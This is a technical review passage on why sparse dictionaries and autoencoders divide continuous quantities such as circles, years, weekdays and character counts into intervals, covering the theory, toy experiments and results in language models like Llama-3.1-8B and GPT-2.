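| Cannot be split statistically | Two if independent, one if the sample of places makes them dependent | One, with as many dimensions as the curve occupies | One by the indices, a mixture by the exact formula |
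| A manifold with its scalings | One sheet, if points between known places are meaningful | One curve, if points between known years are meaningful | Seven rays, with little evidence for a continuous ring |
| What later layers read | Unknown, and may differ by task | Unknown, and may differ by task | A number, when adding days in Llama-3.1-8B |

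## Why a sparse dictionary divides a continuous quantity into intervals

A dictionary divided Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count into ten ranges, which could come from the model or from the way researchers train dictionaries. To find out what training contributes, researchers can train a dictionary on a shape that has no boundaries, such as a circle. Any intervals the dictionary finds there must come from the method.

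### A circle and N atoms

Suppose a model stores the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and all positions are equally common. The strictest form of a sparse autoencoder's sparsity cost allows only one active atom per point. The best dictionary of $N$ atoms then spaces them evenly and rebuilds each point from the nearest one, so each atom covers an arc of $\pi/N$ on either side. A point at an angle $\delta$ from its atom has a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$, and the average is

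$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N}\sin^2\delta\;d\delta \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}$$

This gives 0.03 for 10 atoms, 0.008 for 20 and 0.0003 for 100. The dictionary has to cut the circle into intervals, but the positions of the cuts are arbitrary, because turning all the atoms by the same angle leaves the error unchanged. Two training runs could therefore divide the year at different dates.

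Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a feature occupies $d$ directions, its activations fill at least a small patch of that space, and at most $k < d$ atoms can be active at once. The number of atoms needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ then grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. For the circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so halving the largest error takes about twice as many atoms.

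If two atoms can be active at once, three atoms 120° apart already rebuild the circle exactly, because every point lies between two neighbours and some mixture of the two reaches it. Further atoms can't reduce the error. They do reduce the other part of the loss if it penalises the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the midpoint between two neighbours, the strengths add up to

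$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos\varphi}{\cos(\pi/N)}$$

The sum is 1 at an atom and $1/\cos(\pi/N)$ midway between two atoms.

| Atoms | Mean squared error, one active | Summed strength midway, two active | Average summed strength, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 1.01 | 1.008 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 1.0005 | 1.0003 |

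Each atom's activation now rises gradually as the point moves away from one neighbour and falls gradually as it approaches the next. The ten atoms for the character count behave in much the same way.

Under an L1 penalty, adding another atom to a dictionary for points on a circle always lowers the loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the condition under which a new atom can't help, which is that the reconstruction error at every point is below a threshold. A point that lies exactly on an atom is at the threshold, because the penalty slightly shrinks the atom's strength, and every other point on the circle is above it. The benefit gets smaller as atoms are added. Going from 10 atoms to 11 lowers the average summed strength by 0.006, and going from 20 to 21 lowers it by 0.0008.

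The objective therefore doesn't set a particular number of intervals. If a quantity takes only a finite number of values, the division ends with one atom per value. A large enough dictionary trained on 100 ages along a curve should learn 100 atoms. If it learns ten instead, one per decade, something other than this objective must have stopped the division, such as the size of the dictionary.

Dalili and Mahdavi show that the same pressure exists in more dimensions. If a feature fills a sphere evenly and the L1 penalty isn't too large, adding almost any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the loss, even though the existing atoms already span that subspace. Their proof doesn't cover dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest strengths. The pressure there is probably indirect, because the limit of $k$ atoms applies to the whole activation, so describing the year with one atom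 instead of two leaves an atom for something else.

Their tests on synthetic data fit this explanation. A dictionary with 64 active atoms spread a 16-dimensional feature over about 32 atoms, while one with 32 active atoms spread the same feature over about 647. A four-dimensional feature took about 8 atoms in both cases.

Methods other than sparse autoencoders can also divide a circle. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes an objective that preserves the similarities between data points. In its best solution, each unit responds to one part of the circle, and these parts overlap.

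### Quantities along a straight line

A sparse dictionary doesn't need to divide a quantity into intervals if the model stores it as a length along one ray from the origin. One atom pointing along the ray can represent every value by changing its strength, so a second atom has no benefit. Dorrell proves that the best wide dictionary under an L1 penalty needs at most one atom for each ray that contains data, where the rays start from the dictionary's offset, the constant it adds to every reconstruction.

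The position of the offset can itself create a boundary. When the penalty is weak, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. If every text mentioned an age and the model stored age along a line, the offset would sit at the median age. One atom would respond to older people and another, pointing the opposite way, to younger people. The model would seem to have separate "old" and "young" features, although the ages in the training text alone would determine the boundary.

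A quantity that most text doesn't mention shouldn't be split this way. Dorrell shows that one atom is enough if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. But Dorrell cites earlier work that found such opposite pairs in dictionaries for Gemma 2, and the atoms in those pairs were active on 10% to 50% of the data.

A sparse dictionary can divide a scale into intervals even when the model represents it as a straight line, so finding intervals isn't evidence that a representation is curved. The two-direction code that separates an age from its intensity is an example. Suppose the direction that marks the mention of an age has a value of 1, and the age direction runs from −1 for a newborn to 1 for the oldest person. The ages then lie on a straight line that misses the origin, so each age is in a different direction from the origin. Two unit-length atoms pointing at the ends of the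 line can rebuild every age exactly, but for an age in the middle their strengths add up to 1.41. A third atom pointing at the middle needs a strength of only 1. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the strengths, therefore favors adding the third atom and dividing the scale.

### Competition for atoms

An atom used to divide a circle more finely isn't available for another feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether this could stop large dictionaries from finding rare features. They first trained dictionaries with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added atoms, and it leveled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of them.

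They then treated the dictionary's $N$ atoms as a budget, using a model that Ari Brill had developed for the scaling of neural networks. Feature $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of activations and receives $n_i$ atoms, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it is present. They assumed that each atom serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the losses add up:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

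A feature that is simply on or off needs one atom, and a second gains nothing. If all features were like this, a dictionary of $N$ atoms would learn the $N$ most common ones. A manifold can keep absorbing atoms. To see how many, Michaud and colleagues assumed two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large α means that feature frequency falls quickly with rank. A small β means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly as atoms are added, so even the thousandth atom is still useful. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of atoms proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency.

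If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and a growing share of the atoms goes to common manifolds. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features.

A single manifold can use up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α at 0.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off features. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million atoms represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million atoms were used on the manifold.

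The circle is a much milder case, with β equal to 2, because both the error with one active atom and the avoidable part of the penalty with two fall as $1/N^2$. In the same simulation, this gives the manifold only about 13,000 of the 100 million atoms. A sheet, such as a map, needs atoms in two directions, so β is about 1 and the sheet gets about a million atoms. In general, β is about 2 divided by the intrinsic dimension, so with α at 0.5 a manifold would need more than four intrinsic dimensions to absorb most of the dictionary. Years have one and places have two, so they are unlikely to crowd out most rare features, though the dictionary may still divide them into intervals.

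The allocation rule also suggests how the intervals should vary in width. When β is 2, the density of atoms along a curve is proportional to the cube root of how often each part occurs. If recent years were eight times as common as early ones, their atoms would be twice as close together. A dictionary can therefore divide recent history more finely just because people write about it more.

### Are real dictionaries in the harmful regime?

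Michaud and colleagues left this question open, because nobody knows the true α or β. To estimate α, they ranked the atoms in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 by how often they fire. On logarithmic scales, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and they took α to be about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α violates the model's assumptions, though it is on the harmless side of the threshold. Both readings also assume one atom per feature, which is in doubt. A second estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gave values between 0.07 and 0.34, but they called it highly speculative.

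They trained dictionaries on spheres of various dimensions to estimate β. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with a β of about 0.05. This estimate is probably too low, because the total loss includes a sparsity penalty that remains however many atoms there are.

Varying the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2 made the loss level off at about two atoms per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Distances might vary like this if a model represents some mentions of a feature more intensely than others. Michaud and colleagues thought this levelling off was probably the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm in practice.

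According to the circle calculation, a finer division would still lower the penalty at every distance from the centre, even when that distance varies. The encoder probably prevents this division. It switches an atom on when a weighted sum of the activation passes a threshold. On a thin circle, this picks out an arc. On a thick ring, the same threshold picks out a wide arc among the points far from the centre and a narrow one, or none, among the points near it. Dictionaries that keep the $k$ largest strengths compare the atoms with one another, so they could still divide a thick ring by angle, but Michaud and colleagues tested only encoders with thresholds. The variation they used was also much larger than the shifts towards the centre of the ring in the weekday experiments.

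They also looked for crowded atoms in real dictionaries. If thousands of atoms covered one low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring atoms would point in almost the same direction. Few atoms in dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B had such a close neighbour. In some of these dictionaries, between 10 and 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the dictionary they examined, those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the atoms that did fire responded to single digits or letters. A dictionary for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, though these could be duplicates.

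This is evidence against thousands of atoms on one circle, but a moderate number of intervals would go undetected. With ten atoms evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbours is only 0.81, and it exceeds 0.97 only with at least 26 atoms.

### Shattering, capture and dilution

A dictionary could in principle avoid intervals through compact capture, in which one fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole manifold. In Bhalla and colleagues' formal definition, the group has no more atoms than the manifold's embedding dimension and reconstructs every point to within a chosen error.

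They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose the manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span exactly this subspace, and the cosine similarity between any two different atoms in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. If the dictionary rebuilds the manifold with a small error, an idealised procedure for choosing the strengths will use essentially those $k$ atoms, and the error from keeping only them will also be small.

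The conditions are demanding. All similarities must be below 1/3 for a circle, and below 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts. The theorem also assumes that the right atoms already exist, and does not show whether training would produce them. The L1 results suggest that training tends to add other atoms even when the right ones exist. The idealised procedure chooses the atoms for each activation by a step-by-step search, whereas a trained encoder must choose them in one pass.

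Another difficulty arises when strengths can't be negative. Two perpendicular atoms span a plane, but without negative strengths they can rebuild only a quarter of a circle centred on the offset. Covering the whole circle takes at least three atoms, one more than the definition allows. Bhalla and colleagues also scored groups with up to two extra atoms, which could include the third atom needed.

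When capture fails, the dictionary tiles the manifold in one of two ways, which the table compares with capture. The last column refers to couplings between pairs of atoms, which Bhalla and colleagues estimated with an Ising model, a method from physics. A positive coupling means two atoms fire together more often than the rest of the dictionary explains, and a negative one means they do so less often.

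| Regime | Atoms for one manifold | Atoms active at one point | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as its embedding dimension | The same group everywhere | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, different in each region | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, in groups that overlap from region to region | Mixed |

The circle, where only one atom is active at each point, is a pure case of shattering. In dilution, many atoms redundantly represent the same region, and no small group of them represents the whole shape.

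### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset of known manifolds to see which regime training leads to. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed each of the 48 in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that large ones wouldn't dominate the training. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise.

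They trained dictionaries of 512 atoms on 2 million such points, keeping between 3 and 25 atoms active. For each shape, they then kept only the few atoms whose directions best matched it and measured how much of the shape's variance those atoms reconstructed.

This capture score peaked when about four atoms were active, matching the number of shapes in each data point. Dictionaries with fewer active atoms shattered the shapes and shared atoms between unrelated ones, while dictionaries with many more diluted the shapes. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account by the same team, describes dilution as conceptually between the other two regimes, but in this experiment it appeared at the highest numbers of active atoms.

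The score's peak at four active atoms is puzzling. The shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so rebuilding four of them by compact capture should take 10 or 11 active atoms. Four allows an average of only one per shape, and compact capture of a circle needs a fixed pair. The score may peak there partly because each shape's reconstruction is concentrated in few atoms, so discarding the others loses little. The couplings were clearest with 8 to 16 active atoms, when they divided the dictionary into clean groups, one per shape. These results are better evidence that the number of active atoms changes how a dictionary represents a shape than that four is the right number here.

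Even where capture failed, Bhalla and colleagues could recover the shapes by grouping atoms with strong positive or negative couplings and rebuilding the data from each group. Splitting a shape into intervals therefore doesn't destroy the information about it, but a researcher who inspects one atom at a time will see only a fragment of the shape.

### Dictionaries made of subspaces

If intervals arise because each atom is a single direction, replacing atoms with blocks of several directions should reduce the number of intervals. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for one feature that fills a sphere. They limit how many blocks can be active, but not how many directions can be active within a block. With a suitable penalty on the blocks' dimensions, the best solution uses one block for the whole feature.

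*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced a similar method, the block-sparse featurizer, for image models. Its blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts it recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested that method on 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved. Each feature was matched to the block or atom that fired most consistently with it. Blocks of three directions recovered the features with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single atoms. Grouping the atoms after training raised the atoms' score to as much as 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the best grouping method scored 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

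The blocks still split some features, nearly always in two, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually covered perpendicular directions of the same shape rather than separate intervals of it. Every feature had a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so none was impossible to capture. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand the cause. A selection rule that stopped overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

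Making the atoms points instead of directions doesn't solve the problem. The strengths in such a dictionary must add up to 1, so each reconstruction lies between a few of the points. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when an activation is the sum of two manifolds, the points have to cover combinations of the two. If ten points were enough for the year alone and ten for the latitude alone, the dictionary would need about a hundred to cover both, and none of them would represent only a year.

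### From toy data to language models

The circle example shows that training a sparse dictionary can create intervals that aren't in the data. An atom that responds only to the 1960s is therefore weak evidence that a language model treats the 1960s as a unit. But toy data can't show that a language model's representation is smooth, since the model could store real bins, as in the ten-bin code for age.

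Retraining the dictionary could help to distinguish a continuous quantity from real bins. On an even circle, the boundaries can shift from run to run and should multiply as the dictionary grows, whereas the edges of real bins should stay in place. But stable boundaries wouldn't prove that the bins are real, because uneven data could also fix them in place.

Toy datasets also leave out much of what makes real activations difficult. Bhalla and colleagues' 48 shapes occupy 126 directions in total, so they could all fit in the 128-dimensional space without superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) comes closer to a language model, with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions.

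Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary's atoms match a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of dictionary on synthetic data whose features occurred independently. Three of the four explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real features are correlated, which should make them harder to recover.

Two studies begin to connect the toy results with trained networks. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on a toy model whose activations had a known geometry, and found atoms that covered complementary regions of a single shape. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) compared layers within two larger models and found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly a dictionary's reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew. On 150 synthetic manifolds,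 intrinsic dimension controlled that rate, consistent with the circle calculation, and curvature controlled the error that remained in the largest dictionaries.

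## How real dictionaries divide years, days and counts

Nobody has a list of the shapes in a language model, as they do for a toy dataset. Bhalla and colleagues therefore started from quantities whose shape they had already seen in Llama-3.1-8B, such as years, weekdays and temperatures, and examined how dictionaries trained on ordinary text represent each one.

### Five kinds of dictionary

The 25 dictionaries were trained on layer 19 activations from 500 million tokens of general text. Each had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. The dictionaries were of five kinds, which differ in how they keep most atoms inactive.

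| Kind | What limits the active atoms |
|---|---|
| Standard | An L1 penalty on the sum of the strengths |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each atom, below which it stays off |
| TopK | Only the *k* largest strengths survive for each token |
| BatchTopK | The largest strengths across a batch of tokens survive, *k* per token on average |
| Matryoshka | As in BatchTopK, but smaller parts of the dictionary must also rebuild the activation on their own |

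In every kind of dictionary except the standard one, about 64, 128 or 256 atoms were active per token. The main analysis used only the 16 of the 25 dictionaries that reconstructed more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

To test whether the dictionaries captured each shape compactly, the researchers rebuilt it from a growing number of its best-matching atoms, as they had with the toy shapes. If a dictionary captured a circle compactly, the score would stop improving after two or three atoms. Averaged over shapes and dictionaries, the score kept improving well after the number of atoms passed the shape's embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues concluded that current dictionaries dilute these shapes, spreading each one over many partly redundant atoms.

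The average could hide an exception, such as one kind of dictionary that captures one shape well. Some of the extra atoms may also describe other things that vary in the prompts. For example, each of the 420 weekday prompts mentions a time of day too.

### Years and weekdays

To study years, Bhalla and colleagues used prompts made of "The date is" followed by one of 199 years. They plotted the responses of the ten most relevant atoms in each dictionary against the year. In most dictionaries, some atoms fired every ten years, tracking the final digit, and others carried information about the decade. The responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped.

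These divisions may come from how Llama-3.1-8B tokenizes numbers. It splits a four-digit year into the first three digits and the last one, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". The activations in this experiment come from the last token, so an atom that fires for every year ending in 7 may be responding to the token "7", and an atom for the 1980s may reflect information that attention heads copied from "198". In that case the decade boundaries would be present in the model, and a dictionary would be correct to divide years there. The code would resemble the two one-hot digits in the artificial example more than a smooth timeline. However, the smooth responses suggest that neighbouring digits or decades have similar activations.

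Song titles would make a better test, because most contain no digits, so the model has to recall the year. If a dictionary still had atoms that fired on titles from years spaced ten apart, the tokenizer could not be the direct cause of that pattern.

For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space containing the seven days, including places where no real activation lies. They passed each point through a dictionary and coloured it by its strongest atom. Every kind of dictionary gave each day its own region, but the borders differed in shape. TopK dictionaries divided the space by angle, like slices of a cake, while standard dictionaries divided it along flat boundaries.

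The difference comes from the encoders. Doubling a point's distance from the centre doubles every atom's strength, apart from any offsets, so a TopK dictionary still selects the same atom. A standard dictionary uses a fixed threshold, which forms a flat boundary that need not pass through the centre.

Most of these borders run through space that contains almost no activations. Gupta and colleagues found that weekday activations in the same model form seven clusters, and found little evidence that the gaps between them are meaningful. The seven regions therefore correspond to clusters in the model's activations, but their exact borders depend on the dictionary and hardly affect how it describes an actual activation for Tuesday.

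### The number of intervals

Whether a dictionary's intervals are facts about the model depends on three questions: how many intervals there are, where they fall, and whether neighbouring atoms belong to the same quantity. The evidence on each is quite different.

The number of intervals usually depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that one atom in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary contains a complete list of indivisible units. They moved atoms between dictionaries of different sizes, which showed that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second dictionary on the atoms of an existing one and found that atoms in large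 dictionaries were often combinations of atoms from a smaller one.

A finely divided circle would give the same result. Suppose a small dictionary has atoms at 0° and 36° on a circle, and a larger one adds an atom at 18°. The added atom equals about 0.53 times the sum of its two neighbours, so it would decompose into them. But an atom that combined two separate properties, such as "month" and "winter", would also decompose. The finding is evidence against treating any one dictionary as the true list, but it doesn't show how much of the splitting comes from continuous quantities.

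Michaud and colleagues raised the concern that a growing dictionary could keep dividing a curve ever more finely. The main evidence against this comes from the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found atoms with very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening at higher counts. The angles between the atoms were also fairly consistent. Gurnee and colleagues cite these results against the concern and call the division "in some sense *canonical*".

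Noise may stop the division. The model's estimate of the count is typically off by about 5 characters, which could turn a thin curve into a thick one. In the toy experiments, dictionaries with thresholds soon stopped dividing a thick ring.

The evidence that the division stops is stronger than the evidence that it stops at exactly ten intervals. The researchers found the ten atoms by looking for smooth profiles and large differences between counts, and a different criterion might have given a different number. They also found some splitting by line width. Three atoms responded to counts of about 20 to 45, but one did so at every line width, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the edge. The extra atoms evidently represented combinations of the count with another quantity. The comparison covered only one kind of dictionary, and a TopK dictionary might have divided the same curve differently.

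### Where the intervals fall

Dictionaries trained on the same data often learn different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this can happen because many tilings describe a curve equally well, as with the evenly filled circle. If they are right, atoms for continuous quantities should vary more between runs than atoms for properties that are either present or absent. Comparing the two groups would test this more directly than measuring overall instability.

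A character count, unlike a circle, has a fixed starting point. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first atom, which then determines the positions of the others. This would explain why the ranges recur, but it wouldn't make the boundaries between them part of the model's computation. The boundary heads, which compare the count with the line width, rotate the whole curve and work the same way on either side of a boundary between ranges.

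The dictionary's training text could also determine where the boundaries fall. Every line that reaches 100 characters has passed 20, but many lines end in between, so high counts are rarer. Under the allocation rule that Michaud and colleagues derived, rarer parts of a curve should get fewer, wider intervals, as they do here. The curve also stretches at higher counts, so its shape may also contribute. Retraining a dictionary on mostly long lines, with the model unchanged, would help separate these explanations. If the intervals moved, their positions would be a product of the training text.

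### Whether neighbouring atoms belong together

Dictionaries match much better on whole shapes than on single atoms. Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries using optimal transport, a method that finds the best overall matching between two collections. The atoms' directions matched poorly across dictionaries, and their strengths on random text matched slightly better but still not clearly. When they used only inputs from one known shape, the match was strong. The dictionaries used different atoms for the points on a shape but arranged those points in much the same way.

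Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately has to preserve the distances between them. Although the agreement is good evidence that the shape is in the activations, it only weakly supports any particular set of atoms as the right group for that shape.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in another type of autoencoder. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces spanned by all the units agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. But the comparison of spaces covers the whole dictionary, and two dictionaries could span the same space yet group the directions within it differently.

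### One label, one fragment

Researchers often interpret an atom by having a language model describe what its activating texts have in common. When an atom covers only part of a curve, the description covers only that part. In Goodfire's account of the Llama-3.1-8B experiments, an atom at one end of the temperature curve has the label "Cold weather and its effects", and one at the other end has a label about extreme heat. Both labels may be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the two atoms lie on one scale with mild weather between them.

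Steering with a single atom has a related problem. Suppose a model stores the month on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher wants to turn an activation at 0° towards an atom at 36° by adding more and more of that atom.

| Amount of the 36° atom added | Resulting angle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.0 |
| 1 | 18° | 1.9 |
| 4 | 29° | 4.8 |

Even the largest addition falls short of 36° and moves the activation far off the circle, to a place the model may never have encountered. Removing the old position and then adding the new one would reach the target exactly. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why steering with single atoms is often ineffective or brittle. The geometry supports their explanation, but they did not compare steering with one atom to steering with a whole group. The closest evidence comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, whose edits to a model's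 answers about ages worked smoothly when they followed the curve and erratically when they followed a straight line.

### Grouping atoms by when they fire

If one atom is only a fragment of a curve, a researcher could try to reassemble the curve by finding its other atoms. Engels and colleagues found the circles for weekdays and months by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. This works when neighbouring atoms overlap a lot. But four atoms can cover a circle at 90-degree intervals, and each then has a cosine similarity of 0 with its neighbours, no higher than with an unrelated atom. The directions that best span a subspace may also be perpendicular.

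Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of firing instead. They record each atom $i$ as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, and fit an Ising model:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The constant $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between atoms $i$ and $j$. If two atoms fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, the coupling between them should be close to zero.

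As with the toy shapes, atoms with a strong positive or negative coupling go into the same group. The researchers then check whether each group's strengths vary mainly along a few directions, as they should if the group describes a low-dimensional shape.

To compare the method with simpler ones, the researchers took the three best atoms each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The couplings and one simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does, separated these nine atoms into the right groups most clearly. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation between strengths both failed. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the atoms. The full procedure, run without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a BatchTopK dictionary. It also found an unexpected group that tracks measurement error and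 imprecision in scientific texts.

Exclusion is hard to detect between rare atoms. If two atoms each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together by chance on only one token in 100 million. Not seeing them together in a million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that they exclude each other. The method needs either a very large sample or text in which the quantity is common.

Bhalla and colleagues also found dilution in current dictionaries, and its mixed couplings make the groups less clear. They consider grouping a workaround until better dictionaries exist, but even an imperfect group can be useful. For weekdays and colours, they recovered the shape best by projecting the original activations onto the space that three atoms span. This worked better than rebuilding them from the atoms' strengths, probably because the projection doesn't depend on when each atom switches on.

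### Groups of directions as units

Another repair is to train dictionaries whose units already have several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B. Their GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 units, each a group of six directions, and 20 units are active per token. They compared it with ordinary dictionaries that had the same total number of directions and the same number of active strengths.

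Part of the comparison measured absorption, which occurs when the atoms that usually represent a property stay weak or inactive and other atoms represent it instead. This part covered ten families of words, including weekdays, months, numbers and countries. The comparison also measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the family member, such as Tuesday, from one group or from up to six ordinary atoms.

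| Measure in GPT-2 | Best ordinary dictionary | Groups of six directions |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption within word families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct family member identified | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Model's prediction quality retained | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score for written explanations of units | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The absorption scores aren't quite comparable, because a six-dimensional unit tends to miss less than a single atom. The test of family members is fairer, since both sides had at most six directions. It also shows a limit of tiling, because six atoms that each responded to a single member could distinguish at most seven members, enough for the weekdays but not for the months. Absorption within families also depended on the dimension of the groups, rising from 23.9% to 43.4% when each group had two directions instead of six.

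The lower score for explanations suggests that larger units don't solve the labelling problem. A single atom's label may describe only a fragment, but a group that responds to many related values is harder to describe in a sentence.

In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 atoms that responded to month names in an ordinary dictionary and 8 groups that did so in theirs. Part of this reduction comes from counting groups instead of individual atoms. More tellingly, the averages for the months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, within a single group. In prompts where the model expected a month, removing the subspace of such a group lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. An equivalent edit for weekdays lowered the probability of weekday names from 90% to 45%. These edits show that the groups affect whether the model names a month or a weekday at all, but they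 don't test whether position within the group determines which one.

A group can also merge several quantities, unlike ordinary atoms, which split one quantity into pieces. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each in a separate region of its six dimensions. Training on groups therefore doesn't guarantee one unit per quantity.

### Units that measure squared distance

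Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis took a different approach in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which Dooms and colleagues developed further in 2026. In a bilinear autoencoder, the strength of a unit is a weighted sum of squares:

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction and each $\lambda_j$ is a weight. Consider a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and a unit with two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane, each with a weight of 1. The unit's strength is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle $\theta$. One unit therefore responds equally to all twelve months, whereas an ordinary dictionary would need several atoms.

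This unit identifies the plane in which the months lie, but its strength doesn't indicate which month it is. To find the month, a researcher has to project the activation onto the unit's directions, which is how Dooms and colleagues draw their pictures. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the products of pairs of entries in the activation, and these products are the same for $x$ and $-x$. If the months lay on a circle centred on the origin, the training objective therefore couldn't distinguish January from July.

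Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5 (0.8B). Each unit had one direction in the most restricted version. Units in the second could mix a few directions from a shared list, and units in the third could mix any number. As expected, the less restricted versions rebuilt the activations better at every layer tested, since each version can do everything the more restricted ones can.

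The number of dimensions per unit depended heavily on the restriction. In the middle version, five directions described most units well, and many needed fewer. Without the restriction, most units used nearly all the available dimensions. A unit's dimension is therefore partly a product of the method, as is the number of intervals in an ordinary dictionary. One unit from the middle of the network's later layers responded to particular years, but the years lay along several straight lines rather than on one timeline. Dooms and colleagues chose their examples by hand and have not yet tested whether removing such units changes the model's output.

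### Latitude and longitude

No study seems to have measured how a sparse dictionary divides latitude and longitude in a language model, although in 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark suggested using sparse autoencoders to look for a geographic mesh. Bhalla and colleagues collected activations for about 4,000 prompts that give a pair of coordinates and end with "are in the country of". They describe the resulting shape as a hierarchical tree, but report no separate result for how their dictionaries divide it. Because the model is about to name a country at the end of each prompt, its activations there would probably be grouped by country even if it represented places on a smooth map elsewhere. Dalili and Mahdavi included countries and US cities among their word families, but they measured how well a group identifies a place, not whether neighbouring places on the map are also neighbours in the group.

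Two studies apply sparse autoencoders to vectors that represent places but don't come from language models. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) uses location encoders, which are networks that turn coordinates into vectors. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses vectors for individual pixels of the Earth's surface. Neither can show what a model learns about places from text. But the second study trains dictionaries of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms with three random starts each, and a study of language models would need the same kind of comparison across sizes and starts.

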